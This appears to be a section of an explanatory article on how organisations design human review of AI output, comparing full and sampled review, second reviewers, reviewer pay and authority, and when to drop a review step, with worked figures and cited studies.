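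Skipping a human check whenever the software finds no problem is risky, because the software can be confident and wrong. Agarwaal and colleagues considered skipping the question about an ad's script whenever the script judge found nothing. That would have removed the question from 60 of the 88 reviews in which a reviewer marked a script problem, so the company asks it every time. A safeguard that takes less work is to have people closely examine a random sample of what the software lets through.

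Reviewers can also check a sample instead of looking quickly at every item. Suppose four reviewers have six hours each, 4,800 items arrive that day, and 2 percent (96) are wrong. The hit rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Every item quickly | A random sample closely |
|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 4,800 | 960 |
| Time per item | 18 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Hit rate on items examined | 30 percent | 80 percent |
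| Errors caught | 29 | 15 |
| Errors let through | 67 | 81 |

Quickly reviewing every item stops almost twice as many errors that day as checking a sample. The sample catches 16 percent of errors, so quick review would lose its advantage if it caught less than that. The testers in Anthropic's experiment would have fallen below that level, since they stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

The sample also puts the system's error rate at about 2 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 3 percent. This estimate comes from the 15 errors the close reviewers find in 960 items, corrected for the errors they miss. The quick reviewers find 29 errors but can't tell whether that is most of them.

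Close reviewers also have more time to work out why an item is wrong. Suppose they trace a third of the errors to one cause, and engineers remove it after ten working days. The system then makes 64 errors a day, of which the close reviewers catch about ten in their sample and let through 54. If the quick reviewers never find the cause, they still let through 67 a day. Close review of a sample therefore lets through more errors in the first ten working days but makes up the difference in the next ten. If nobody can fix the system, it never makes up the difference.

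Sampling is a poor choice when a single error can do irreversible harm, because four-fifths of the items in this example get no review. It also doesn't give every job applicant the human involvement that British law requires for a decision not to count as solely automated. Having people review every high-risk item and a sample of the rest often makes more sense than having them review everything or only a sample.

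### Plans and finished work

Agents take too many small steps for anyone to judge them all, but people can judge the plan or the result. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three kinds of oversight: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing what it did afterward. It concludes that each is necessary but limited.

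A plan shows whether the agent has understood the task, and users reject plans far more often than single actions. But it can't show mistakes the agent will make later. Finished work can show problems that no single step reveals. Reviewers of the product ads watch the whole ad first, because they can spot a repeated scene or a background that jumps only when they see the scenes together. The agent has already acted by then, so this kind of review suits a draft or a code change better than a payment.

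When people review a large piece of work, they also find it harder to object to a small part of it. Agarwaal and colleagues' company therefore lets reviewers send one scene, line or caption for repair without changing the rest of the ad. Under the company's default rule, an ad fails if the product is wrong in any scene. Based on the reviewers' marks, that rule alone would reject 117 of the 120 ads, so a program that rejected every ad would reach almost the same verdicts. Reviewers mainly contribute by showing which part needs fixing. In a separate test, the repair tool fully corrected garbled text on the product in 18 of 26 scenes. An edited ad goes through the whole review again, which takes more time but can catch faults the repair introduced.

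### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can double the work in a step, and the benefit depends partly on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to 60 percent of errors and 10 percent of correct items. If either can stop an item, they stop 84 percent of errors and 19 percent of correct items. If both have to object, they stop only 36 percent of errors and 1 percent of correct items. Letting either reviewer stop an item makes sense when a missed error does much more harm than a delay.

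The ad study suggests that extra reviewers help most with problems the automated judge hasn't flagged. When several people reviewed the same scene, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge hadn't flagged were each reported by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Some of the 26 may have been false alarms, and reviewers may have agreed more on flagged problems because they all saw the judge's finding.

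As the nurses' double-checks showed, a second person who knows the first answer may add little. A reviewer may also add little when they and the AI rely on the same information. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring said people don't allow for this overlap. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using.

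### Pay, time and authority

None of these arrangements will work well if objecting leaves reviewers worse off. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that people get worse at detecting errors over time, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it's worth.

Paying people to find errors becomes expensive as systems improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that more reliable AI can make it harder and costlier to motivate people to oversee it. A simple model shows one reason. If a reviewer earns a bonus for each error caught, examining an item is worth their time only when

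bonus × base rate × hit rate > cost of examining the item

Checking an item for 90 seconds costs 50 cents at $20 an hour. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they check for, the bonus per error caught has to exceed $62.50 to make checking worth their time when 1 percent of items are wrong, and $625 when 0.1 percent are. Conscientious reviewers will check anyway, but a company shouldn't depend on that alone. It can lower the required bonus by planting errors that also earn it. If planted errors raise the share of wrong items to 4 percent, about $16 is enough. The company also has to count false alarms, or reviewers can earn more by objecting to everything.

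Rewarding good outcomes doesn't necessarily make people check more carefully. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes an experiment in which 2,512 people decided on loan requests with the help of an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would default. They could also read an explanation of the prediction. They skipped it most often when their bonus depended on whether the borrower repaid. They may have thought that following the prediction was the surest way to earn the bonus.

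Reviewers also need enough time, and locking the "approve" button doesn't give them that. The ad company's software won't accept a review until nearly all of the ad has played, but one reviewer still sped up and marked fewer faults. Assigning fewer items per shift or adding staff would ease the pressure to finish quickly.

The case for giving reviewers authority and protecting them from penalties rests mostly on reasoning. A reviewer should be able to halt a queue without asking the manager whose target depends on that queue. The organization should judge a refusal by what the reviewer knew at the time, even if the item later turns out to be harmless. Faas and colleagues found that experts who checked AI-graded tests wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. These requests came from four small workshops,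 and nobody measured whether meeting them helped people find more errors.

### Removing a step that catches nothing

Reviewers may find no errors because the system makes almost none or because they aren't really checking. Planting errors can show which is true. If reviewers catch the planted errors but find no real ones, the step still serves as insurance, because the next version of the model may be worse. If they miss the planted errors too, and redesigning the step doesn't help, there is a good case for removing it.

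A human step in which nobody really checks costs money and delays good work. It can also make other people less careful. Engineers may not build an automatic test because they believe a person reads every item, and customers may not ask for a second look because they think they have already had one. An organization that removes the step should announce it, so that the people affected know software decides alone and can ask for other protection.

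The strongest argument for keeping the human step is that it may do more than catch errors. Even if the reviewer approves an item without reading it, the step adds time in which someone else might notice a problem, and it leaves a record of who approved the item. It may also give people affected by a decision someone to complain to, and it keeps employees in contact with the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people need practice to stay competent to oversee AI, and that the AI is now getting that practice instead.

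But there are better ways to get each of these benefits. A timer can delay an action, and a log can record it. Appeals need staff with the time and power to reverse decisions, which people clearing a queue seldom have. Clicking "approve" also does little to prepare employees to judge difficult cases. They would learn more by doing some of the work without the AI.

A company may remove the reviewers immediately and never pay for what was meant to replace them. It should have the log, the appeals staff and the practice work running before it closes the review queue, and keep examining a random sample afterward. Where the law requires a person, as California's does when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, the company must keep the step and make it work.
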